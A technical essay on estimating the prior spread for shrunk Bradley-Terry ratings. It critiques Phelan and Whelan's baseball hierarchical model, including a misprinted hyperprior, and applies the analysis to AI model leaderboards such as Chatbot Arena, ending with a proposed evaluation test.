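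Shrinkage also changes the order of the teams. The Dodgers move from third to first and Washington passes Boston, although all these teams played the same number of games. This is probably because errors are correlated between groups that seldom meet. Teams played only about 20 of their 162 games against the other league, so the season's results gave a poor estimate of the gap between the leagues. The average American League team was 0.14 above the average National League team on raw ratings, but only 0.05 above on posterior means. A calculation from about 300 games between the leagues predicts almost exactly this much shrinkage.

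Phelan and Whelan also list MAP ratings for 2017 and cite their closeness to the maximum likelihood ratings as support for the shortcut, but the listed ratings don't satisfy the MAP condition. Cleveland's MAP rating is 0.47, compared with 0.52 for maximum likelihood. With σ near 0.26, the condition requires Cleveland's actual wins to exceed its expected wins by almost seven at a rating of 0.47, but lowering the rating from 0.52 to 0.47 reduces expected wins by only about two. A MAP rating that met the condition would be much closer to the posterior mean of 0.35. The listed MAP ratings therefore make the shortcut look safer than it is.

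### A misprint in the hyperprior

The 2017 preprint by Phelan and Whelan prints the wrong rate for the Gamma hyperprior, so copying it gives the wrong answer. They correctly define the rate as the mean divided by the variance, which works out to 2N/σ̂. But after substituting the variance, they print 2N/σ̂², and they repeat the error in the summary of the full model. The mean of a Gamma distribution is its shape divided by its rate, so the printed hyperprior has a mean of σ̂² instead of σ̂. For the hyperprior based on the 2016 season, the mean becomes 0.069 instead of 0.262, or 12 Elo points instead of 46.

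The published results fit the correct formula, so the mistake is probably only in the text. Phelan and Whelan plot the 2017 hyperprior with a σ axis from 0 to 0.5 and a density axis marked up to 10. The correct distribution peaks at about 12, while the printed one would peak at about 45. Their plot of the posterior for σ covers roughly 0.20 to 0.35, far above 0.069. The printed hyperprior also doesn't fit the ratings. A rough calculation with it gives Cleveland about 0.10 instead of the published 0.35, because the hyperprior is so narrow that even a full season would raise σ only to about 0.08.

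The size of the error depends on σ̂. At σ̂ = 0.5, the printed formula halves the spread, and a model with 25 comparisons would keep 28% of its raw rating instead of 61%. At σ̂ = 1, the printed and correct formulas agree, so a test on simulated data with a spread of 1 wouldn't reveal the mistake. Above 1, the printed formula makes the spread too wide. If the ratings are in Elo points, a spread of 87 becomes 7,569 and almost no shrinkage occurs.

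Two other formulas in the preprint have smaller errors. The formula for the slope of the log-posterior has a plus sign where it should subtract expected wins from actual wins, and one of the second derivatives is missing a square in its denominator.

### Three meanings of "freezing"

Many methods estimate the prior's width from the same results they are about to shrink. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with empirical Bayes when ranking eight AI models that set each other mathematics problems and look for errors in the answers. Empirical Bayes picks the width that makes the observed results most probable after averaging over all the strengths the models might have. This fits the width to the models being ranked, but eight models give little information about a population's spread, and the same results determine both the ratings and how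 far to shrink them. Phelan and Whelan avoid using a season's data to set that season's hyperprior. This could be called freezing something from the earlier round, which can mean three different things.

The simplest method is to fix σ at a number. Carpenter's first Bayesian model, for example, gives every player a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1. A leaderboard could set σ to last round's 0.5 and publish it before voting opens, so that everyone could work out then how much the prior would shrink a raw rating. But σ would stay at 0.5 however far apart the new models turned out to be.

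Phelan and Whelan instead fix the hyperprior, so new results can still change the estimate of σ. The size of the change depends on how tight the hyperprior is and how many comparisons there are. Suppose the hyperprior comes from the ten models with σ̂ = 0.5, and ten new models with a true spread of 1 get 25 comparisons each. The posterior for σ would typically peak at about 0.65. B would rise from 0.61 to 0.73, about halfway to the 0.86 it would be if σ were set to the true spread.

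The new round has more influence when it has more comparisons. If both rounds have the same number of models, the new votes carry roughly B² times as much information about σ as the hyperprior. That is 37% as much when B is 0.61, and about as much as the hyperprior when comparisons are plentiful. A looser hyperprior would also give the new round more influence. Carpenter's second model, for example, has a log-normal hyperprior centred on 1, with a 95% range from about 0.4 to 2.7. With results from 50 simulated players whose true spread was 1, the estimate narrowed to a 90% interval from 0.95 to 1.36.

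The third possibility is to carry over each competitor's own rating, so a strong team starts the new season with a prior centred above zero. Chess ratings work similarly, since players keep their points from one tournament to the next. Phelan and Whelan's method does not carry over any information about individual teams, because that would violate Whelan's first requirement for a fair prior.

Carrying over a model's old rating, rather than only the spread, can make a large difference to its new rating. Suppose a model rated 0.6 last round wins 12 of its 24 comparisons against average opponents this round. If only the frozen spread σ is carried over, its new rating is exactly zero, whatever the value of σ. With a prior centred on its old rating and a standard deviation of 0.3, its new rating would be 0.39, or 68 Elo points above average, even though it won only half its comparisons this round.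 If the model hasn't changed, a leaderboard can instead include its old votes openly in the data. A new model has no old votes or rating to carry over, but the spread estimated from earlier models can still be used to shrink its rating.

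## Why does the approximation break down when comparisons are few?

Phelan and Whelan calculate the spread from raw ratings as if they were the true log-strengths. This works tolerably well after a 162-game season, but the raw rating of an AI model with 25 votes depends a lot on luck. Suppose that each raw rating r is the true log-strength plus an independent normal error, and that every model has the same sampling error s, about 2/√n after n evenly matched comparisons. This normal approximation ignores lopsided matches and unbeaten models, which make the problems below worse.

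### Luck widens the raw ratings

The variances of independent quantities add up, so the mean square of the raw ratings is about

σ² + s².

The shortcut uses the square root of this as its estimate, σ̂, so it counts luck as real differences between models. The table shows the result when the true spread is 0.5 and the next round has as many comparisons per model as the last.

| Comparisons per model | Typical σ̂ | Correct B | B from σ̂ | Typical error with correct B (Elo points) | Typical error with B from σ̂ | Typical error of raw ratings |
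|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 68 | 76 | 110 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 54 | 56 | 69 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 32 | 32 | 35 |

The leaderboard shrinks the next round's ratings too little. If all the models were equally strong, σ̂ would equal s and B would be 1/2, so the leaderboard would keep half of every rating even though the differences were due only to chance. Still, the shortcut loses little accuracy at 25 comparisons, and even at 10 it is more accurate than not shrinking. The bigger problem at 10 comparisons is that σ̂ is infinite whenever a model is unbeaten or winless, which would happen in roughly one round in ten with ten models and a spread of 0.5.

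Luck inflates baseball's estimates too. After 162 games, s is about 0.157, so luck accounts for 36% of the mean square in 2016. Removing it lowers the spread from 0.262 to 0.21, or from 46 Elo points to 36.

Whether the shortcut works depends on s²/σ², which compares the prior's weight with the weight of the results. Phelan and Whelan instead defend it by arguing that a team's wins greatly outnumber λ/σ², the number of wins that count as luck under the prior. For Cleveland in 2017, λ/σ² was about 7 and the team won 102 games. But an average team wins 81, so Cleveland's rating depends on the other 21 wins, and 7 is a third of those.

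### Solving the equations exactly doesn't help

We could drop the shortcut and solve the coupled MAP equations for the ratings and σ together. Under the normal approximation, this takes only a few lines. For a given σ, each shrunk rating is B × r. The other equation sets σ equal to the root mean square of the shrunk ratings, which is B × M, where M is the root mean square of the raw ones. So

σ = BM = σ²M/(σ² + s²).

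Dividing by σ and rearranging gives

σ² − Mσ + s² = 0,

with the solutions

σ = (M ± √(M² − 4s²))/2.

The two solutions are real only if M ≥ 2s. When M is larger than 2s, the larger solution is a local peak of the joint posterior. The smaller one is the low point between that peak and the region where the posterior increases without bound as all the ratings and σ go to zero. When M is below 2s, there is no local peak, and an optimizer that keeps increasing the posterior ends up giving every model the same rating.

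Since M² is typically σ² + s², a local peak usually requires σ² ≥ 3s², or B ≥ 0.75. That takes about 12/σ² comparisons per model, which is 12 for a spread of 1, 48 for 0.5 and 133 for 0.3. With a spread of 0.5 and 25 comparisons, M is typically 0.64, but a peak requires 0.8. Even when a peak exists, it underestimates the spread. If the true spread is 0.5, the peak is at 0.29 with 48 comparisons and at 0.45 with 100.

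Baseball in 2016 fails the test because M was 0.262, below 2s, which is about 0.31. From 2010 to 2016, only the 2012 season reaches the threshold, and barely. The raw ratings for 2017 also fail, with M = 0.27, which confirms that the "MAP" ratings listed for that season can't be a solution of the coupled equations.

### A high peak can contain little probability

The joint posterior density is infinite at zero, but little of the total probability may lie near it. For a given σ, the posterior standard deviation of each log-strength is √B × s, which is close to σ when σ is small. As σ shrinks, the density rises like 1/σ for each model, but the range of plausible log-strengths narrows in proportion to σ. These effects cancel, so the total probability near zero stays finite.

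Averaging over the log-strengths accounts for this narrowing and gives the marginal posterior of the spread σ, which describes how plausible each value of σ is whatever the individual ratings are. *Income, education, and other poverty-related variables* (2023), a study using hierarchical models, notes that the factor multiplying the prior approaches a nonzero constant as the spread goes to zero. A flat prior on the spread then gives a posterior with a finite total.

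Statisticians have long known that joint and marginal peaks can differ. O'Hagan (1976), in *Posterior Joint and Marginal Modes*, explained that people often used joint peaks to avoid laborious integration, and discussed whether marginal peaks come closer to the posterior means. *Hierarchical Models for Relational Event Sequences* (2012) reports the problem in a model of who speaks to whom in 278 high-school classroom sessions. When the data had little information about an effect, the estimate of how much it varied between sessions often went to zero, although the posterior had little probability there.

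MacKay's *Hyperparameters* gives an example of four objects measured at 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8, with a measurement error of 1. A method whose peak satisfies the same two equations as the joint MAP estimate shrinks these sensibly, to 2.8, −2.8, 2.4 and −2.4. MacKay then adds four unmeasured objects. They provide no information, but the same method's estimates for the first four collapse to 0.040, −0.040, 0.035 and −0.035, with error bars of only 0.11. If MacKay averages over the objects' values before estimating the spread, adding the unmeasured objects changes nothing.

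On a leaderboard, the same method could remove the rating differences between established models when a few new models with no votes are added. This would violate Whelan's requirement that the prior not depend on which other competitors are present.

### The stated uncertainty is too small

For N competitors, the standard deviation that Phelan and Whelan give σ̂, σ̂/√(2N), leaves out the sampling error in the ratings. When we have only raw ratings, we estimate their total variance, σ² + s², with a standard error of (σ² + s²)√(2/N). Subtracting a known s² leaves that error unchanged. To convert an error in σ² into an error in σ, we divide by 2σ, which gives

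standard error of σ ≈ σ/√(2N) × (1 + s²/σ²).

The factor in brackets equals 1/B. For ten models with a spread of 0.5 and 25 comparisons each, it is 1.64, which raises the relative uncertainty from 22% to 37%. For baseball, it is about 1.56, which raises the uncertainty from 13% to 20%.

The hyperprior is therefore centred too high and too narrow, and adding models makes this worse. With 100 models and 25 comparisons each, it would be centred on 0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.045, so the true value of 0.5 would be three standard deviations below the centre.

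Phelan and Whelan drop the second derivatives that link σ to the ratings. Keeping them would help only when comparisons are plentiful. Under the normal approximation, including them divides the variance by 2B − 1, with B calculated at the fitted σ. The variance therefore becomes infinite at B = 1/2, where the joint peak disappears.

A simple correction to the Gamma hyperprior is to use a corrected σ̂ and replace 2N with 2NB² in both the shape and the rate. This lowers the shape from 20 to about 7.4 for the ten models. *Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) recommends a similar approach for a different family of priors, where the prior peaks at the most plausible variance from earlier research and its shape parameter reflects how reliable that research was. A good check is to change the shape by 25% in each direction and see whether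 the conclusions hold, as they did in that paper's example.

The uncertainty about the spread is also lopsided. In *A comparison of Bayesian and likelihood-based methods for fitting multilevel models*, Browne and Draper (2006) analysed mathematics scores from 887 pupils in 48 London schools. A normal approximation gave a symmetric 95% interval of 2.2 to 8.4 for the variance between schools, while a Bayesian analysis gave 3.2 to 10.6. The symmetric interval missed some of the larger plausible values.

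### Removing luck from the estimate

The easiest correction is to subtract the sampling variance:

σ̂² = M² − s².

The raw ratings of the ten models in the earlier example had a mean square of 0.25. If each rating came from 25 comparisons, s² would be 0.16 and the corrected spread would be √0.09 = 0.3, compared with 0.5 uncorrected. Dividing the sum of squares by N − 1 rather than N, to allow for centring the ratings on zero, raises the corrected spread to about 0.34. If the models have different sampling errors, we subtract the average of their s² values, but a single model with very few votes can then dominate the result.

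Maximizing the marginal likelihood handles unequal errors better. Under the normal approximation, a raw rating is a draw from a normal distribution with variance σ² + s². The log-likelihood of σ, with the log-strengths averaged out, is therefore

−(N/2) × [ln(σ² + s²) + M²/(σ² + s²)].

In place of the joint posterior's −N ln σ, the log marginal likelihood has −(N/2) ln(σ² + s²), which stays finite at σ = 0. When all models have the same error, the peak is at σ² = M² − s² if that is positive, which is the same result as subtracting the error variance directly. When errors differ, each model has its own s² in the formula, and models with smaller errors get more weight.

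The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm finds this peak by treating the true log-strengths as missing data. Starting from a guess for σ, it works out the posterior of every log-strength. Each has a mean of B × r and a variance of v = Bs². It then chooses the new σ that maximizes the expected value of

−N ln σ − Σλᵢ²/(2σ²).

Setting the slope to zero gives σ² = (1/N) × the expected value of Σλᵢ². The expected square of an uncertain quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, so the update is

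new σ² = (1/N) Σ (shrunk ratingᵢ² + vᵢ).

The joint MAP equations omit only the posterior variances, vᵢ. Shrunk ratings vary less than true log-strengths, and these variances account for the difference. The table starts from the shortcut's estimate for a true spread of 0.5 and 25 comparisons per model.

| Updates | σ with posterior variance added | σ without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
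| 1 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

The first column settles at 0.50 and the second goes to zero. We can apply the update to real votes by fitting the MAP ratings at the current σ and taking each vᵢ from the curvature of the log-posterior at its peak.

MacKay reaches the same estimate by dividing the sum of the squared shrunk ratings by the number of well-determined quantities instead of by N. Here, that number is the sum of the shrinkage factors, so ten models with B = 0.61 each count as 6.1. MacKay compares the correction to dividing by N − 1 instead of N when calculating a standard deviation. Once the number of well-determined quantities reaches about three, using a single estimate of the spread obtained this way often reduces predictive accuracy only slightly, because moderate changes in the spread often have little effect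 on predictions.

### When the estimate is zero

When M² is smaller than s², the marginal likelihood peaks at σ = 0, and every model gets the same rating. With a true spread of 0.3, ten models and 25 comparisons per model, this happens in more than a fifth of rounds.

Dorie (2014), in *Mixed Methods for Mixed Models*, describes an experiment in rural Kenya in which researchers assigned twelve schools to four diet treatments and tested the children's cognitive ability. There was considerable evidence that schools differed even after adjusting for the diets and the children's ages, but maximum likelihood estimated the variation between schools to be exactly zero. Taken literally, that estimate means we are certain that all the schools have the same true average.

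Gelman (2011) explains that a variance estimate of zero usually means that the data contain little information about the variance, not that we are sure it is small. *Analysis of variance* adds that using zero makes the individual estimates look more precise than they are. On a leaderboard, using zero would show all the models tied with no margin of error.

One remedy is a prior on σ that falls to zero at σ = 0. *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models* (Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues, 2013) proposes a default prior that amounts to adding ln σ to the marginal log-likelihood. When the maximum likelihood estimate of σ is zero, the estimate with this prior is about one standard error above zero. If sampling errors are equal and M exactly equals s, the shrinkage factor is 1/√N. With ten models and 25 comparisons each, the estimate of σ would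 be 0.27, and each model would keep 32% of its raw rating instead of none.

The penalty biases the estimate slightly upward when the spread is real. With ten models, M = 0.64 and s = 0.4, it raises the estimate from 0.50 to 0.57. With 30 models and the same M and s, the penalized estimate is 0.52, and the effect disappears as the number of models grows. Dorie derives a slightly stronger penalty, 1.5 ln σ, meant to cancel the leading term of the maximum likelihood estimate's downward bias when each group has many observations. In simulations with as few as five groups, this penalty quickly reduced the bias.

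*A Hierarchical Model for the Ages of Galactic Halo White Dwarfs* (2017) gets the same ln σ term by maximizing the posterior over the logarithm of the spread instead of the spread itself, which multiplies the density by σ. This works, but it also shows that the location of a posterior peak depends on the scale we choose for a parameter. Neither penalty would fix the joint posterior, because adding ln σ or 1.5 ln σ is far too little to offset −N ln σ.

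### Working with the votes directly

So far, the calculation has summarized each model's votes by a raw rating and a sampling error. This summary fails for an unbeaten model, whose raw rating is infinite. We can instead average the Bradley-Terry likelihood of the votes over all possible log-strengths, but this requires an integral that has no simple formula.

Laplace's method approximates the integral by fitting a normal curve at the MAP ratings for each candidate σ and multiplying the height of the peak by the volume under the curve. Penalized quasi-likelihood (PQL), a related shortcut, replaces the likelihood with a normal approximation around the current ratings, updates the ratings and the spread, and repeats. Both are fast, but a normal curve describes one or two yes-or-no results poorly.

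Browne and Draper show how much this can matter for PQL. They used simulated data on whether Guatemalan mothers received modern prenatal care, with 2,449 births to 1,558 mothers in 161 communities. The true variance was 1 between mothers and 1 between communities. These are the estimates from one of the simulated data sets:

| Level | Births per group | Simpler quasi-likelihood method | PQL | Bayesian sampling |
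|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers | 1.6 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Communities | 15 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1.04 |

PQL's estimate of the variance between mothers was only half the true value, but its estimate for communities was much closer. An AI model with 25 votes is more like a community than a mother in how much data it has, so PQL may be adequate for it. PQL would probably shrink the ratings far too much on a leaderboard split into dozens of categories with two or three votes per model in each.

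Full sampling avoids the normal approximation. Phelan and Whelan mention that they could have set their hyperprior this way, by sampling from the previous season's posterior with a vague hyperprior on σ and using the resulting distribution of σ for the new season. They chose the shortcut because it was simpler to compute, but the extra work is small, since they already use sampling for the new season. Carpenter provides a complete Stan program that estimates σ along with the ratings, and labels its log-normal hyperprior "boundary avoiding" because it keeps σ away from zero.

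Other software can also estimate the spread. Browne and Draper list HLM, which uses EM, and MLwiN, which offers quasi-likelihood and sampling. Dorie's program blmer adds priors that keep the estimated variances above zero. Fang and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression in which each comparison is coded +1 for one model and −1 for the other, so a general program for multilevel logistic regression can fit it if it accepts that kind of input.

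Some ranking packages don't estimate the spread. Scorio, a package for ranking AI models, has a Bradley-Terry MAP function that uses the normal prior the user supplies, with a default variance of 1. The function reads a plain number as a variance, not a standard deviation, so someone who wants a spread of 0.5 has to enter 0.25. Entering 0.5 gives a spread of 0.71, and a model with 25 comparisons would then keep 76% of its raw rating instead of 61%.

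### Estimating the spread from shrunk ratings

Another mistake is easy to make when a leaderboard publishes only shrunk ratings. Someone preparing the next round may calculate the spread from the published ratings and use it to shrink the new ones. If this happens every round, the estimated spread shrinks toward zero, as it does when the update is repeated on a single round. The table assumes that the true spread stays at 0.5 and that each model has 25 comparisons per round.

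| Round | σ used | B | Typical error (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 54 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 56 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 60 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 66 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 74 |

By the fifth round, the shrunk ratings are less accurate than the raw ones, which have a typical error of 69 points. Nothing on the leaderboard would look wrong, because the models would seem to be getting closer together.

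Phelan and Whelan avoid this problem because they return to the raw ratings every season. Their estimate is too high each time, but the error doesn't build up. For the season after 2017, the raw ratings would give a spread of 0.27 and the published posterior means 0.19. Subtracting the sampling variance from the raw mean square gives 0.22. A leaderboard can allow this correction by publishing each model's raw rating and sampling error, or its posterior variance, next to the shrunk rating.

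## Does shrinkage predict new comparisons better?

Phelan and Whelan fitted their method to games from the 2017 baseball season up to a cut-off date, predicted how many of the remaining games each team would win, and averaged the absolute errors over the 30 teams. They did the same with maximum likelihood ratings.

| Cut-off | Hierarchical model | Maximum likelihood | Every team wins half (rough calculation) | True strengths known (rough calculation) |
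|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | 8.82 | 24.65 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| 1 May | 7.31 | 12.49 | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| 1 June | 4.72 | 6.90 | 6.8 | 4.2 |
| 1 July | 4.04 | 4.17 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 15 August | 3.32 | 3.26 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

The last two columns, which are not from the paper, use the teams' final records and the approximate number of games left to estimate how two other forecasts would have done. One predicts that every team will win half its remaining games. The other uses every team's true strength, so its only errors come from luck in the games.

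By 15 April the teams had played about 11 games each, and the sampling error of a raw rating was about 0.6, or 105 Elo points, more than twice the spread between teams. Maximum likelihood predictions missed by almost 25 wins, while the hierarchical model's predictions missed by about 9. Predicting that every team would win half its games would also have missed by about 9, so nearly all of the hierarchical model's gain in April came from largely ignoring the early results. By 1 June the hierarchical model did better than both alternatives, missing by 4.7 wins while each of the others missed by about 7.

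From July the two sets of ratings predict about equally well, partly because the raw ratings have become fairly accurate and partly because luck in the remaining games accounts for most of the error. Maximum likelihood's slight lead on 15 August is too small to mean much. Phelan and Whelan also plot the average over the 2011 to 2017 seasons, where the hierarchical model generally matches or beats maximum likelihood all season.

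### What the baseball test leaves out

The only baseline was maximum likelihood with no penalty. The test therefore shows that shrinking helps, but it can't show that choosing the amount of shrinkage from last year's spread works better than a sensible guess.

If the true spread in 2017 was 0.22, which is what remains after subtracting luck from the raw ratings, any guess within a factor of about 1.5 of it would be good enough. We calculate that on 15 April, fixing σ at 0.15, 0.26 or 0.35 would give errors of about 8.0, 8.0 and 8.3 wins. Fixing it at 1, as in Carpenter's first model, would give an error of about 14, still better than the 19 that the same calculation gives for raw ratings. (The actual error for raw ratings was higher, probably because the calculation ignores errors in the opponents' ratings.) Knowing roughly how closely matched baseball teams are would have been valuable,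 but any past season's standings would have provided that.

The test also gives little evidence on whether updating the spread every year helps, because baseball's spread barely changed. If Phelan and Whelan had fixed σ at the 2010 estimate of 0.264, a team would keep about 30% of its raw rating after 25 games. With the yearly estimates, it would keep between 26% and 38%. For a team with a raw rating of 0.5, the difference is at most 0.04, which changes its chance of beating an average team by one percentage point. A sport whose spread doubled between seasons would have been a harder test.

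### Football, basketball and an online survey

Ragain and colleagues ran a wider set of experiments. They estimated the amount of shrinkage from the same games they used for the ratings, so their results are evidence about shrinkage in general, but not about using a spread estimated from earlier rounds.

For the 2016 American football season, they fitted ratings to half the games and predicted each team's win rate in the other half. They then swapped the halves and repeated the procedure ten times. The best version of shrinkage reduced the mean squared error by 16.8%, from 0.0591 with maximum likelihood to 0.0491. With only about eight games per team in each half, luck alone contributes an error of about 0.03, which no forecast could remove. Shrinkage therefore removed roughly a third of the avoidable error. In basketball, where each half has about 41 games per team, the best version reduced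 the error by 9.1%.

The gains were smaller for individual games, at 9.2% in football and under 1% in basketball. A single game's result is mostly luck, so better ratings can improve its prediction only slightly. Likewise, a test of an AI leaderboard that scores predictions of single votes will show small percentage gains even when the ratings improve a lot.

In the football results, the gain also depended heavily on how the sampling errors were estimated. Ragain and colleagues tried six methods, and the gain ranged from 0.9% to 16.8%. The two worst methods resampled the actual results. A football team plays 10 of its 16 games against opponents it meets only once, and resampling within such a pair gives the same result every time. That treats the result as if luck played no part in it, so we shrink too little. The two best methods instead simulated new results from the fitted ratings. Sparse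 AI leaderboards have many pairs with a single vote, so resampling their votes could cause the same problem.

Ragain and colleagues simulated seasons on the real football schedule to compare the ratings with known strengths. They drew the 32 teams' strengths at random 1,000 times and generated a season's results each time. Shrinkage reduced the squared error of the strengths by 51% on average, but the error in the win probabilities by only 12%. The strengths were scaled to sum to one, so a few dominant teams probably account for much of the 51%. Overrating a dominant team has little effect on its win probabilities, because it is likely to win anyway. The simulated teams' log-strengths had a standard deviation of about 1.3, or 223 Elo points, which is a far wider spread than among baseball teams.

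The experiment most like an AI leaderboard used an online survey by the *Washington Post*. Readers saw two political figures at a time and chose which had had the worse year in Washington, giving 143,704 comparisons among 67 people. Ragain and colleagues fitted ratings to samples of different sizes and predicted the remaining votes. Shrinkage substantially reduced the error in predicting single votes when samples were small, but helped less as samples grew. It clearly improved predictions of overall win rates even in fairly large samples.

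They also predicted how often baseball batters would reach base, using only 5% of the 2016 season's data to fit the ratings. Shrinkage reduced the error by up to 17.2%. Before fitting, however, they removed every player who had won or lost all of their match-ups, because maximum likelihood can't rate them. This excluded about 41% of the batters, though only 1.6% of the data. Shrinkage makes the most difference for these players, so the experiment probably understates how much it would help a leaderboard with unbeaten models.

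Simple methods can also predict well from sparse data, because flexible models need more results before they can describe games more accurately. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that many real games depart significantly from the Bradley-Terry formula, yet the basic Elo rule often predicts better than more flexible models when players have played few games.

### What has been tried with AI models

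No published study appears to have compared a carried-over spread with both a fixed penalty and a re-estimated spread on AI comparisons, but several studies address part of this question.

Prolific's *HUMAINE* leaderboard sounds the most similar, because it uses what Prolific calls a hierarchical Bradley-Terry-Davidson model. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, had participants talk to two anonymous AI models at once and judge them on five criteria. The leaderboard's first release covered 27 models and 21,352 sets of judgements. The HUMAINE paper, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), covers 28 models and 23,404 participants.

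Davidson's extension of Bradley-Terry allows for ties. If one model has an advantage of η over another, the chances of a win, a tie and a loss are in the ratio

e^η : ν : e^(−η),

where a larger ν means more ties. HUMAINE estimates a separate ν for each criterion, which makes sense because 65% of judgements on trust, ethics and safety were ties, compared with 10% of judgements on the overall winner. When there is no tie, the log-odds of a win are 2η, so anyone reusing HUMAINE's skill values as log-strengths would have to double them.

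The hierarchical part of HUMAINE concerns the voters. Each AI model has a baseline skill, plus adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. HUMAINE estimates the typical size of these adjustments from the votes, so the age adjustments shrink toward zero if age groups hardly disagree. The published description gives no spread for the baseline skills and only requires them to sum to zero. HUMAINE therefore shrinks disagreements between groups of voters, while Phelan and Whelan shrink differences between competitors.

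Shrinking the baseline skills would have changed them little, because each model had about 1,700 comparisons on each criterion. Petrova and colleagues report rankings and differences between groups, such as an average shift of 2.8 places across age groups, but not how well their statistical model predicts held-out votes.

In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (October 2026), Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues use a hierarchical model that shrinks ratings of student work rather than of AI models. They consider teachers who compare two pieces at a time, and use active learning, which chooses the next pair based on the results so far. Their model estimates the spread afresh from each dataset, with a broad prior on it. They tested it on simulated comparisons of 5 to 25 items, running each setting 50 times.

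The model generally recovered the true order better than an earlier Bayesian method, and Jayasinghe and colleagues attribute its faster learning to its hierarchical structure. But the earlier method estimates a separate preference for each pair without giving each item a strength, so the advantage could come from the Bradley-Terry formula instead of the hierarchy. The items also differed a lot in strength. Even in the noisiest setting, the spread works out to about 1.8 in log-strength, or over 300 Elo points, so an item with 20 comparisons against equally strong opponents would keep about 94% of its raw rating.

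Their results on choosing which pairs to compare may be more useful to leaderboards. Picking the pair with the most uncertain outcome worked best at low and moderate noise, but at the highest noise, picking the pair expected to separate the items most clearly worked better.

The closest test on AI votes carried a quantity other than the spread of ratings from old models to new ones. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) examined whether voters favor the stronger model more heavily when two models are closely related. In one such pair, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while results against other models implied 60.3%. Across 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes, the log-odds between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as large as Bradley-Terry ratings predict.

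A correction for relatedness and ties, with four to six parameters, improved predictions of held-out votes. Bakshi and colleagues then froze the parameters and applied them to newer models. The gains in predicting head-to-head odds were too small for the test to confirm, even though the newer release had 135,634 votes. This suggests that a test with plenty of votes per model may be unable to detect a small improvement. It doesn't show that a frozen spread would fail, because shrinkage adjusts every poorly measured rating rather than particular pairs, as the correction does.

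Other work on AI comparisons carries over different information or shrinks different quantities. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026) combines human votes on 298 pairs of models with predictions from an AI reward model, and uses what the pairs have in common to improve the margins of error on their win rates. *Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) uses existing benchmark scores to reduce the number of human votes needed to rate a new model. Those scores provide information about individual models, not about the population.

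People who publish ratings handle sparse votes in different ways. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of the French arena Compar:IA, uses no penalty. *RSI Arena* (2026) rates models from 795 votes in one stage and 1,096 in the next, using the penalty from Arena's software. Sun and colleagues use one fixed penalty for both DSArena's main ranking and its much sparser rankings by voters' reasons.

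### A test that would decide it

Chatbot Arena has already published the votes needed for a direct test. Its large public log covers 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024, and the smaller release covers 53 newer ones. We could sort the models by launch date, estimate the spread from the earlier group, and treat the later group as the new roster. No model should appear in both groups.

For each new roster, we would draw a small random sample of votes, fit the ratings, and predict the votes left out. Sampling 5, 10, 25 and 100 comparisons per model would show where any advantage disappears. The methods to compare are:

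- equal ratings for every model;
- maximum likelihood, with just enough of a penalty to keep the ratings finite;
- a fixed σ, at several values chosen without using the earlier round, including 1;
- a frozen σ from the earlier round, with luck subtracted;
- Phelan and Whelan's hyperprior, with the corrected centre and width;
- a σ re-estimated from the new sample, with a penalty that keeps it above zero.

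Testing the fixed penalty at several untuned values is better than tuning it, even though tuning might seem fairer. Choosing the penalty that predicts best in the earlier round amounts to carrying over a spread from that round. Testing several values also shows how much the choice matters.

A suitable score is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a method gave to the actual result. A coin-toss forecast scores 0.69, and lower is better. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* reports a strong correlation between accurate predictions and accurate rankings, so the score should also give some indication of how accurate the leaderboard's order is. All methods have to treat ties in the same way, because most of the improvement that Bakshi and colleagues found came from modelling ties. They should also turn ratings into predictions in the same way, unlike in the baseball test,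 where the hierarchical model averaged over many plausible sets of ratings and maximum likelihood used a single set.

A rough calculation shows where a difference could appear. It assumes a true spread of 0.5 in both rounds and an earlier round with the same number of models, each with 1,000 comparisons. The figures are typical rating errors in Elo points.

| New round | Correct σ | Frozen σ | Re-estimated σ | Fixed σ = 1 | Raw ratings |
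|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 models, 10 comparisons each | 68 | 70 | 74 | 82 | 110 |
| 20 models, 25 comparisons each | 54 | 55 | 56 | 61 | 69 |
| 20 models, 100 comparisons each | 32 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 |

Any reasonable amount of shrinkage gives most of the benefit. A frozen spread predicts noticeably better than a re-estimated one only when the roster is small and comparisons are very scarce. Even in the first row, the advantage is only about 0.005 in log loss, which would take several thousand held-out votes to detect. A fixed σ of 0.5 would do better than any of the estimates here, but only because the calculation assumes that 0.5 is the right value.

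The number of rosters limits the evidence more than the number of votes does. Each roster provides only one example of a spread carrying over, and 129 models make only about a dozen separate rosters of ten. Related models aren't independent examples either, so the margin of error should come from resampling whole families of models, as Bakshi and colleagues did for their main results. They also found that the variance of results in the large log was 1.7 times what independent votes would produce, so the usual sampling errors are probably too small.

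Repeat voters may be one cause. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that its Arena votes don't identify the voters and that one person may have cast several. HUMAINE would make a good second test because its participants are recruited and its data include their age, ethnicity and politics. By February 2026 the dataset had grown to 174,000 votes on 33 models, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026).

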